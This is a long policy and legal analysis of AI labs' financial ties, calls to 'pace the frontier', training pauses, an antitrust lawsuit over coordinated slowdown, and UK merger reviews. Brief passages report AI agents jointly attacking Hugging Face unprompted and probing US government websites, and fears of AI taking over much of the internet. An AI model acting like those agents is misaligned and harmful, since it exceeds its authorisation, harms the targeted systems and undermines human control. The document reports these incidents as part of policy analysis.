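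Owning a stake in a rival makes slowing down more likely only if the owner is behind the company it partly owns, because the leader cuts safety out of fear of the follower. Google may be behind Anthropic, which it partly owns. Karpf (2026) wrote in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the race.

But the effect disappears if a company without a stake is closer behind than the shareholder. If OpenAI trailed Anthropic by 0.3 and had enmity of 0.8, Anthropic's safety level would be 0.375 whether or not Google owned any shares. A few cross-holdings therefore do little to improve safety in a close race with several competitors.

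A stake also makes a joint slowdown more expensive for the owner. Suppose Google slows down alone and loses 10 to Anthropic. Its Anthropic shares gain 1.3, so its net loss is 8.7. If both companies slow down and each loses 10, Google loses 11.3, with 10 from Gemini and 1.3 from its Anthropic shares. Under most pacing proposals, all the labs would slow down together, so Google's stake could make it less willing to accept them.

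Whether cross-holdings encourage a joint slowdown depends on whether the slowdown would raise or lower the labs' profits. Labs spend so much on research that spending less might raise their profits for a while, as long as they all kept to the slowdown. Google would then gain from both its own higher profits and its stake in a rival lab.

### Evidence from other industries

Economists have studied a similar question in industries where the same investment funds own shares in several competitors, which they call common ownership. The best-known study, *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018), found that common ownership had raised American air fares by 3 to 7 percent on the average route. Part of its evidence came from BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival fund manager, which changed the ownership of airlines for reasons unrelated to fares.

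Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) reanalysed the airline data in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*. The measure of common ownership combines who owns the airlines with each airline's share of the passengers on a route. They found that the measure's link with fares came from the passenger shares, which can move with fares for many reasons other than ownership. In *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry*, Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) tested whether common ownership affects breakfast cereal prices. Prices were more consistent with companies maximising only their own profits than with companies also taking into account their shareholders' stakes in rivals.

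These results don't transfer easily to AI. Sceptics doubt that a fund with a few percent of an airline can get its managers to compete less, but Google needs no such influence because it owns shares in a rival itself. Its managers can hardly overlook a stake this large. According to Lichtenberg, its parent Alphabet has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its private stake. Ownership therefore affects Google's incentives more directly than the funds' holdings affect an airline's. But less competition might not improve safety, because companies could charge more and still release AI models just as quickly.

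### Why a host may want the industry to keep growing

Renting compute to a rival gives a company a different interest in that rival. If SpaceX found renting out compute more profitable than developing AI, as Musk has warned, it might eventually stop competing at the frontier, leaving one fewer team in the race. In the race model, going from five teams to four raises the leader's average lead from a sixth to a fifth, which allows the leader to be more careful.

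But SpaceX leases chips to both Anthropic and Google, and extra chips could help Google catch up. A lease's effect on the race depends on whether the company renting the chips is ahead or behind. A supplier that leases to both the leader and a company behind it makes more money and leaves the gap between them about the same.

The table compares the effect of each tie on a company's own finances when somebody slows down.

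| Tie | The company slows its own AI models | The partner slows down alone | All labs slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in a rival | Recovers a little of what it loses | May lose on the shares | May lose on its own AI models and on the shares |
| Rent from a rival | Can lease out the chips it frees | Still receives the minimum payments | Receives lower rent once contracts expire |
| Fees for selling a rival's AI models | May sell more of the rival's | Has fewer new ones to sell | Has fewer new ones to sell |

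A short pause by Anthropic would cost Google and Amazon little rent, since the minimum payments would continue. They would lose more in sales fees. According to Lichtenberg, sales through their clouds and Microsoft's made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. SpaceX has more rent at risk, since Anthropic can give notice from January 2027.

A long industry-wide slowdown would hurt every host. If it cut rents by 10 percent, SpaceX would lose about $3.7 billion a year on the Anthropic lease alone once the companies renegotiated the price. So hosts could have good reason to accept one tenant's pause but oppose a rule that reduced everyone's need for compute.

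### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that partly tested these incentives (Amodei, 2026). It gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors, which could outrun people's ability to control it. The second was that a large group of AI agents had cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

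The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each lab lets outside evaluators work inside it, with roughly the access of an employee, to check its safety practices and its promises.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Amodei noted that this was legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

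Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which it could do without any rival's agreement. The evaluators could check from inside the lab whether it had slowed down, and a compute host's records could provide an outside check.

Rivals answered Dario Amodei's call to slow down within hours. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Altman agreed on the need for pacing, said his company had been discussing it for weeks and promised evaluators the same access. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) lists Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, among those who agreed. That report is second-hand, so the position of Google, which has the most ties to Anthropic, is the least certain of the three.

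None of these replies committed a company to slow down. Altman's promise had some substance, because evaluators with that much access could report things OpenAI would rather keep private. Musk's reply required nothing of SpaceX. In 2023, three years before the lease, he had signed an open letter calling for a pause, then announced his own AI company a few months later. The lease is therefore not needed to explain his agreement in 2026, and that agreement is a poor guide to what SpaceX will do.

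President Trump immediately rejected the idea and on 14 September called it a "sick conspiracy". Three days later, Grech noted that neither Altman nor Musk had publicly supported it since.

Critics suspected a commercial motive. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was ahead and about to sell shares when it asked everyone to slow down, and he doubted that the industry should regulate itself. Trent thought that pacing would protect the leading companies from competition. A leader benefits if everyone slows down equally, because it keeps its lead. This could explain Amodei's essay, but not Altman's support for it, since by Karpf's account Anthropic was beating OpenAI.

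OpenAI's own troubles explain Altman's position better. Two weeks after the essay, the company disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites over the summer. Hours later, it paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Condon also reports that lawmakers and technical experts were pressing labs to slow down.

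These pauses also show that large payments to hosts don't prevent a short pause after an incident, though they might still discourage a long one. OpenAI has signed contracts worth almost $690 billion at face value with Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon, and it still stopped training twice.

### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November, in a sequel to the September essay, Anthropic announced a delay of its own (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next AI model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the two main purposes were to protect the model weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as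 its developers intend. Unlike OpenAI's pauses, the delay was not prompted by an incident.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also called for a law that would make labs wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable AI model to develop later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated the effects. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median results and warns that those for the waiting periods are very uncertain:

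| Measure | Forecast effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

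Lifland thinks the estimate for the six-week delay is slightly too low. Even so, the delay gains only about two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of its length, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because the delay might erase much of Anthropic's lead without noticeably slowing the field.

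If so, the delay shows that Anthropic will give up some commercial advantage, but it is little evidence of whether a rival that owns shares in Anthropic would do the same. Google and Amazon may even have profited. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading that day. A rise of that size was worth about $13 billion to Google. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the price had dipped below $83 the week before, but shareholders did not panic at the idea of Anthropic slowing down.

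Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind the delay. Amodei hopes that a leading lab with good safety practices will push others to copy them, but Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's effort to stay ahead also pushes others to build more powerful AI faster. SpaceX's lease supports both sides of this argument, because the extra chips help Anthropic stay ahead. In the race model, a longer lead allows more safety, but the model assumes that rivals' capabilities are fixed, while real rivals can respond by buying more chips.

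### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a different kind of slowdown a week before Anthropic's announcement. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that the limits would use perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity measures how well an AI model predicts text after pretraining. For each word, take the probability *p* that the AI model gave to the word that actually came next. Then:

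Loss = average of −ln *p*

Perplexity = *e*<sup>loss</sup>

A perplexity of 5 means the AI model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, so each lab would individually adopt a minimum and not go below it until the lab had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring its AI's behaviour.

On 30 November, the day of Anthropic's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that labs would need to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

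Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed shared measures, offered to collaborate and published Anthropic's own loss figures in return for OpenAI's, but also listed drawbacks of using loss. It misses much of what makes an AI model capable, because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model learns to solve problems and write code. Labs could also manipulate the measure easily, and a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

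This last drawback matters for hosts because a lab that reached the limit on loss could keep using its chips for reinforcement learning and for serving customers, so the limit need not reduce the rent hosts receive. Lifland prefers a cap on the compute that labs use for AI research. This would reduce hosts' income more, because research takes most of Anthropic's compute. Lifland reports that Amodei considers such caps less promising than blocking AI models that become more capable without matching improvements in safety.

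Anthropic has a financial reason to take that view, since under a cap it might still have to pay for chips it could no longer use for research. But Amodei might hold the same view even if Anthropic had no such contracts, because a cap on compute restricts careful and careless research alike. The hosts' positions would be more revealing. If Google, Amazon and SpaceX supported limits on loss but opposed caps on compute, their rental income would be a likely reason.

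Publishing loss curves before anyone has accepted a limit could make the race slightly more dangerous. The curves help labs learn when they are nearly level, and in the race model, labs that learn this cut back on safety. But labs can hardly agree on a common limit without knowing where each of them stands.

### Ties and responses compared

If business ties made companies more willing to slow down, the companies with the closest ties to Anthropic should have responded most strongly.

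| Company | Known ties | Response to the call for pacing | Slowdown of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tenant of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX | Made the call | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks |
| OpenAI | No direct tie to Anthropic; some of the same hosts | Agreed within hours, then proposed capability limits | Paused training in July and September, each time after an incident |
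| SpaceX | Hosts Anthropic and Google | Musk agreed in three words | None known |
| Google | Hosts Anthropic, sells its AI models and owns 13.4% of it | Hassabis reportedly agreed | None known |

Rivals with weaker business ties to Anthropic seem, if anything, to have been more willing to slow down. OpenAI did the most to slow down and had the weakest ties. The two companies have no publicly known lease, sales agreement or shareholding between them, and a large one would probably have appeared in Anthropic's prospectus.

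OpenAI and Anthropic are indirectly connected through Microsoft, which owns about 27 percent of OpenAI and had agreed to invest in Anthropic before Amodei wrote the essay. Microsoft would gain if the two labs competed less. But OpenAI gets no share of Anthropic's profits through Microsoft, so its incentive to race stays the same. Nothing in the public record suggests that Microsoft asked Altman to agree.

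OpenAI's support shows that a lab can back pacing without owning part of the rival that proposes it. Ties may still have an effect, but OpenAI had also suffered the worst incidents, which gave it a strong reason to slow down that Google and SpaceX lacked. Four companies are too few to separate the effect of ties from the effect of incidents.

Anthropic's delay offers a slightly better test, because it runs into January 2027 and no incident forced it. If Google held back a new Gemini during the delay without an incident of its own, it would be more plausible that its stake in Anthropic influenced the decision. If Google rushed out a new model to catch up, that would be consistent with its owning only 13.4 percent of Anthropic.

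## Whether competition law allows rivals to agree on safety

Google can hold back a new Gemini for safety reasons without breaking American competition law, but the same decision could become illegal if Google first promised Anthropic that it would do so. The law treats an agreement between competitors much more harshly than a decision one company makes alone. Chatbot subscribers sued four labs on this ground in September 2026, six days after Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for pacing.

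### What section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints.

Courts can infer an agreement from companies' conduct, even without proof that they wrote or said anything to each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain asked eight film distributors for the same restrictions on cheap screenings, in a letter that named all eight. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court upheld the trial court's inference that they had agreed with one another, although nobody proved that they had talked. A court could draw a similar inference if a lab published a plan for all its rivals to follow and they carried it out. But similar behaviour alone is not enough, because competitors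 often act alike for their own reasons. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege further facts that make an agreement plausible.

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal in themselves, or *per se*, chiefly fixing prices, limiting output and dividing up customers. The companies cannot defend these by showing that they did some good, and executives can go to prison for them. Courts judge most other agreements by weighing their effects, under what lawyers call the rule of reason:

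1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition.
2. The companies show that it also has a benefit for competition, such as a better product.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the benefit with less restraint.

Safety fits awkwardly into the second step. An American engineers' society forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, because companies may not justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Labs that agreed to stop racing because racing is dangerous would be making nearly the same argument. They would have a better defence if they showed that the agreement made their models more reliable and therefore more useful to customers.

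### Four kinds of cooperation

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways for labs to work together directly, from testing each other's models to pausing development when a model crosses a safety threshold. The table places four of the main options on the legal scale. The second column is a prediction, because no court has ruled on any of them for AI.

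| Cooperation | Likely treatment | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings | Courts weigh the effects; usually lawful | Findings that reveal prices, launch dates or training plans |
| Common testing standards | Courts weigh the effects; usually lawful | A promise not to sell models that fail, or a test designed to exclude a rival |
| A joint delay | Uncertain; could be illegal in itself | No fixed end, or no link to a particular danger |
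| A cap on capability | The most likely to be illegal in itself | Labs that set the cap and punish each other for exceeding it |

When a lab warns its rivals about a jailbreak, they can use the warning to improve their own products, which benefits customers. The warning becomes legally riskier if it includes how an unreleased model performed and when it will go on sale.

Rivals can lawfully set standards together as long as the process is fair. Makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, packed a vote to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used American safety code, and the Supreme Court refused in 1988 to shield them from antitrust liability. The shared scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google would carry less antitrust risk if smaller labs could help write it and every company stayed free to decide how to respond to a high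 score.

In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled that year. AI labs that agreed to a joint delay would be holding back a possible danger rather than a safety improvement, but both cases involve competitors agreeing on how fast their products improve. The carmakers' case also shows why officials might distrust an industry that offers to coordinate its own safety work.

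A cap on capability looks most like a limit on output. The labs could reply that capability is a quality of the product, not a quantity, and that courts usually condemn an agreement outright only when they have long experience with that kind of agreement. This might persuade a court to weigh the cap's effects instead. The labs could still lose, because the four companies sell the leading chatbots and the plaintiff could point to the obvious alternative of each lab slowing down on its own.

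OpenAI's proposal for limits based on perplexity is meant to avoid this problem by having each lab adopt its own limit. This will not protect the labs if each adopts a limit only because the others have promised to. Publishing loss figures, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, carries less legal risk than exchanging them in private because customers and researchers can use them too. But a plaintiff could argue that the labs use the published figures to check on one another.

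### Buist v. Anthropic

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026 in the federal court for Northern California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as users in Florida and California. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they allege the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that they seek an injunction, a jury trial and three times their damages.

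The plaintiffs accept that the safety concerns may be genuine. *Chatbot subscribers accuse AI giants of antitrust law breach* (So, 2026) reports that they support any company's independent decision to slow down and do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their complaint is about "collective restraint", which they say makes subscriptions less valuable.

Their case rests on a few public statements, starting with Amodei's essay of 12 September and the replies from the leaders of the other three labs. In the essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). On 14 September Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before beginning. A day later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane,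 confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer, the replies as acceptance and the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Stan notes that the plaintiffs cite no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. According to Hetzscholdt's *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem* (2026), the plaintiffs also allege that a working group had existed since July, but ChatGPT wrote that article, so this detail needs to be confirmed.

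Lehane's statement is the plaintiffs' best evidence because it confirms private contact between competitors, but it doesn't establish what they discussed, which may have been tests or incident reports. The request for a waiver is weaker evidence because a company can ask whether it may do something without having done it. A court that penalized labs for asking would also discourage them from seeking legal permission openly.

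The case against SpaceX looks weakest, because Lehane did not name it as one of the companies in the talks and Musk's only known contribution was a three-word reply.

The companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment, and no formal defence has been reported. They will probably argue that praising an essay is not a commitment, and that each later slowdown had its own cause. OpenAI's September pause, for instance, followed an incident. They could also dispute the harm, because subscribers would have to show how much better their chatbots would have been without the alleged agreement. That would be hard even for a known delay. The AI Futures Project forecast that Anthropic's delay would be only a matter of days, which suggests the difference might be small.

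The case appears to be at an early stage, and no ruling had been reported by early December 2026. A judge would normally decide first whether the alleged facts make an agreement plausible. If the case goes forward, the plaintiffs could demand emails and meeting notes, which would be far better evidence than anything now public.

The complaint seems to rely little, if at all, on the compute deals. Stan writes that every fact in it comes from a named executive's public statement or a press report, and neither Fortune nor So mentions a lease or a shareholding among the evidence. The complaint could still cite a press article about a lease, but the alleged agreement does not depend on a lease.

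### How a compute deal changes the case

A lease gives two competitors a lawful reason to talk. SpaceX and Anthropic have to discuss delivery dates, repairs and future capacity, so a record of frequent meetings would be weak evidence of a secret agreement. A court also would not infer an agreement merely because the companies had the opportunity to make one.

But the lease would make a secret agreement easier to run. Companies that collude need to detect cheating and punish it. A host could detect it through its power records and punish it by ending the lease. The same tools would make hosts useful for verifying a public slowdown, so any such verification scheme would need clear legal authority.

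The defendants could also point out that SpaceX and Anthropic greatly enlarged their lease between May and October 2026. Companies that had secretly agreed to slow down would have little reason to do this. The plaintiffs could reply that the extra chips were for serving customers, so the companies could still have agreed to limit training.

Competitors may sometimes include a restraint in a legitimate deal that would be illegal by itself. The restraint has to be secondary to the deal and reasonably necessary for it. Lawyers call this an ancillary restraint, and courts then weigh its effects instead of condemning it outright. Here is how the test might apply to a hosting contract:

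- A host's right to suspend a model that is attacking other systems protects its other customers, so a court would probably accept it.
- A rule that stops the host from using the tenant's data to build its own models makes the tenant willing to sign, so it should also pass.
- A promise by the tenant to train nothing above a certain size does not help the host to supply computers. The companies would have to defend it as a cap on capability.

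Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to something close to the last example in October 2025, when they limited how much computing Microsoft could use to pursue AGI with OpenAI's technology. That cap is easier to defend because it covered only Microsoft's use of technology licensed from OpenAI, and Microsoft could still build a system of any size without that technology. Labs could not use the same reasoning to justify limits on each other's independent work.

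Consumers have also challenged a supply deal directly. In *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), a proposed class action that does not name OpenAI as a defendant, the plaintiffs claim that Microsoft's compute contract with OpenAI itself illegally restrains competition. PYMNTS reports that the plaintiffs acknowledge that the restrictions have eased but call them a "sword of Damocles" that a competitor holds over OpenAI. Microsoft responded that the partnership promotes competition and responsible development.

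A host that limits a rival's access to chips on safety grounds might face a claim like Bryant, and if several hosts agree on the limit, they might face one like Buist. A host would face the least legal risk if it acted alone, under a published rule that applied equally to its own models.

### What information barriers have to separate

An information barrier keeps facts that one part of a company needs away from colleagues who could misuse them. In a compute lease between competitors, the host's operations and billing staff need to know how many chips the tenant uses. The people who plan the host's own models do not. A useful barrier would keep the following from them:

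- the tenant's forecasts of how much capacity it will need and when
- power and usage records detailed enough to reveal a training run
- planned release dates, prices and large customers
- safety results that show how capable an unreleased model is

The tenant also needs an information barrier, because its negotiators may learn when the host plans to reclaim chips for its own training. They should not pass this on to the staff who schedule the tenant's releases.

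Safety warnings have to cross the barrier quickly. Companies can use a clean team, a small group, often including outside lawyers, that sees the sensitive material and passes on only what the other company needs. For example, if Amazon found a dangerous flaw in Claude, the clean team could send Anthropic the full method and tell Amazon's model developers only what they needed to protect Amazon's own products.

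Information barriers work poorly at the top of a company. Musk runs both the SpaceX business that leases out computers and the one that develops Grok, and no rule can make him forget a tenant's plans. Reports to senior executives could contain only totals, such as the monthly rent and the share of chips in use. A director with ties to both companies, such as Google's Donald Harrison on SpaceX's board, could stay out of discussions about the lease or the pace of development.

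### The request for an exemption

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for protection from antitrust claims. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as one for a broad exemption that would let the companies pursue a coordinated slowdown. Amodei's essay had suggested a narrower exemption for certain conversations about safety.

The administration accuses the companies of "moat-digging", or trying to keep new competitors out. The strength of this charge depends on what the exemption would cover. If only the four leading labs slowed down, smaller developers would have time to catch up. The charge is stronger if the leaders could also write standards that newcomers had to meet, particularly standards that required expensive tests.

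Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that seek both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption. The two requests can be consistent, since a company might want permission to cooperate until a law takes effect. But a law that set the limits itself would remove most of the need for an exemption, because each lab would have to obey it. The 60- to 90-day waiting period that Amodei proposed in November would be one such limit.

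Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse but propose a structure for safety talks between the labs in the meantime.

The Buist plaintiffs answer that each company is free to slow down alone, which is legally correct. OpenAI's two pauses and Anthropic's delay show that companies can also do this in practice, at least for weeks. The answer is less convincing for a long slowdown. The plaintiffs themselves quote a July statement in which senior staff at leading labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". That pressure is the reason for wanting an agreement, but competition law exists to preserve competitive pressure.

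### Legal routes to cooperation

The companies have several ways to seek permission, and they differ most in whether they stop private lawsuits.

| Route | How it works | Protection | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress | Lawmakers exempt defined conduct | Can block government and private claims | Any of the four kinds, including a cap |
| US agency letter | Companies describe a plan, and the Justice Department or FTC gives its view | Shows whether that agency expects to object; private plaintiffs can still sue | Sharing findings, common tests |
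| US research joint-venture law | Companies notify both agencies of a joint project | Courts must weigh effects, and damages are single instead of triple | Joint safety research |
| Australian authorisation | The competition regulator consults the public and weighs benefits against harm | Blocks claims under Australian competition law for a set period | Any of the four, if the public gains overall |
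| European exemption | Companies judge for themselves whether they meet the legal conditions | A defence if somebody challenges them | Joint research, standards, perhaps a delay |

Congress could give the strongest protection by passing an antitrust exemption, as it did in 2015 for companies sharing information about cyber threats. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in mid-September that senators had tried to attach an AI exemption to the annual defence legislation. A good exemption would name the permitted subjects, require a government observer and expire after a few years. The Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defence when they cooperate under an agreement the government has approved for national defence. The government used this provision for medical supplies in 2020, but using it for AI would require the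 support of the president, who has called pacing a conspiracy.

An agency letter is quicker to obtain and needs no new law. In 2014 the Justice Department said it did not intend to challenge a platform for companies to share information about cyberattacks, so companies asking to share information about AI incidents would have a closely similar case to cite. A favourable letter about a joint delay is much less likely while the administration opposes such a delay, and it would not have prevented Buist.

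The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a 1984 law on joint research that Congress widened and renamed in 1993, would suit a shared safety laboratory or a joint set of tests. It is a poor fit for an agreement to slow AI development, because it generally does not cover restrictions on the companies' other research.

In Australia, companies can get binding permission for conduct that would otherwise be illegal, including some agreements between competitors to limit output. The regulator normally decides within six months and can grant interim permission sooner. During the pandemic it let supermarkets coordinate supplies. Australian permission would not bind an American court, but the labs could use the public process to test their arguments.

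European law allows an agreement that restricts competition if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. Since 2004, companies have had to assess for themselves whether they meet these conditions, though the European Commission can offer informal guidance on new questions. The Commission's automatic exemption for joint research between competitors applies only if their combined market share is no more than 25 percent, which the leading labs probably exceed.

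Europe may be more open than the United States to letting rivals agree on minimum safety standards. In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement among washing machine makers to stop producing their least efficient machines, partly because society would benefit from lower pollution. AI labs that agreed not to release models without certain safeguards could make a similar case, but they would still have to justify the agreement separately under American law.

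### How much the fear of antitrust blocks

Labs have already cooperated a good deal. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models the same year. Altman's statement that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption also suggests that antitrust law had not stopped the work OpenAI had in mind. A lab that would rather not slow down can use competition law as an excuse, and outsiders would struggle to tell this from real caution about legal risk.

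On the other side, Felstead argues that fear of an antitrust case can deter cooperation even when the fear is unfounded. Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance on safety cooperation in 2024, two years before it called for pacing, so its concern predates the present dispute. The joint federal guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000, also ceased to apply in 2024. Buist then showed how little it takes to attract a lawsuit. Even if the labs win, their lawyers may advise safety staff to meet less often and write less down, which would make it harder to learn from incidents.

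The fear of breaking competition law seems exaggerated for sharing findings and common tests, since the law is fairly permissive there and careful procedures remove most of the risk. It is well founded for a joint delay or a cap. Labs have good reason to ask for permission for these, because they would relieve the pressure to race more than other forms of cooperation. Labs could make the request more credible by seeking an agency letter now for something modest, such as a shared incident database with an independent operator, and leaving limits on capability to a legislature.

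## How competition authorities have reviewed the deals

A competition authority can treat a partnership between two AI companies as a merger even if neither buys the other, and can then block it or attach conditions. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined five such deals in 2024 and 2025. It decided it had no power to review four of them and cleared the fifth.

### What counts as a merger

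The CMA can review a deal only if it meets three conditions:

1. One company gains at least material influence over the other's policy, meaning its strategy and its behaviour in the market.
2. The deal is large enough in Britain. One way to qualify is for the target to have annual UK sales above £100 million (£70 million until the end of 2024). Another is for the two companies together to supply at least 25 percent of some product.
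3. No more than four months have passed since the deal took effect or its main facts became public, whichever came later.

Material influence is a low threshold by international standards. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Government Proposes Reset of the UK's Competition Regime* (2026) explains that a 25 percent stake generally meets it, and that a smaller one can if it comes with something like a board seat. According to Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control*, a company can have material influence without owning any shares if the other company depends on it economically. The next level is de facto control, where one company can determine the other's policy. A move from material influence to de facto control counts as a new merger.

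The European Commission reviews a merger only if the buyer gains lasting control, or "decisive influence", over the target. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not give Microsoft that control. Fortune (2024) reported that EU regulators therefore saw no need for a formal investigation.

In the United States, a purchase can be illegal even if it doesn't give the buyer control. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids a company to buy any part of another company if the purchase may substantially lessen competition, although it exempts shares bought purely as an investment. But the agencies may not learn of a purchase in time, because companies have to report large purchases of voting shares in advance but generally don't have to report purchases of non-voting shares. Amazon and Google hold only non-voting shares in Anthropic, or notes that convert into them.

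Section 8 of the same law bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies. It might apply to Donald Harrison, a Google executive who sits on the board of SpaceX, which competes with Google in AI models and in renting out chips. The ban would apply only if Harrison counts as an officer of Google or sits on SpaceX's board as Google's representative, and if the competing sales are more than a small part of each company's business. No agency is known to have challenged his seat.

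### Why the British reviews ended early

| Deal | Decision | Main question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral, a French AI developer | 17 May 2024 | Did Microsoft gain material influence? | No |
| Microsoft and Inflection, an American AI developer | 4 September 2024 | Is hiring a company's staff a merger, and did it harm competition? | A merger, but harmless |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Was the deal large enough in Britain? | No |
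| Google and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | Did Google gain material influence? | No |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Did Microsoft's influence grow into control? | No |

In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), the CMA set the test for cloud contracts, which was whether the contract made Mistral so dependent on Microsoft's computers that Microsoft could influence Mistral's commercial policy. An exclusive contract would be evidence of such influence, as would a term requiring Microsoft's consent to Mistral's plans, but Microsoft had neither. It supplied a modest part of Mistral's compute, and its €15 million investment would convert into less than 1 percent of the shares. Hirst (2024), in *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers*, criticised the dependency test as so vague that it could cast suspicion on almost any investment.

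The CMA weighs all possible sources of influence together, and Google's partnership with Anthropic also did not meet its test for influence. According to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Google had no votes and no board seat, its supply contract was not exclusive, and Anthropic's main cloud provider was Amazon. The CMA also read many of the two companies' internal documents and found that most of their contact was technical. It saw no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests.

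The British decisions also name companies where FTC staff had referred only to "at least one" partnership. Google and Amazon each had a right to consult with Anthropic's management and advise it on significant business issues. Google's right came from a side letter first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of the letter in April 2024 only because it was looking into Amazon.

The CMA thought this right was unlikely to give Google material influence by itself, partly because other investors had similar rights and might want different things. That reasoning is weaker for a safety decision such as delaying a model, because Google and Amazon would both lose sales fees from the delay and might well give Anthropic the same advice.

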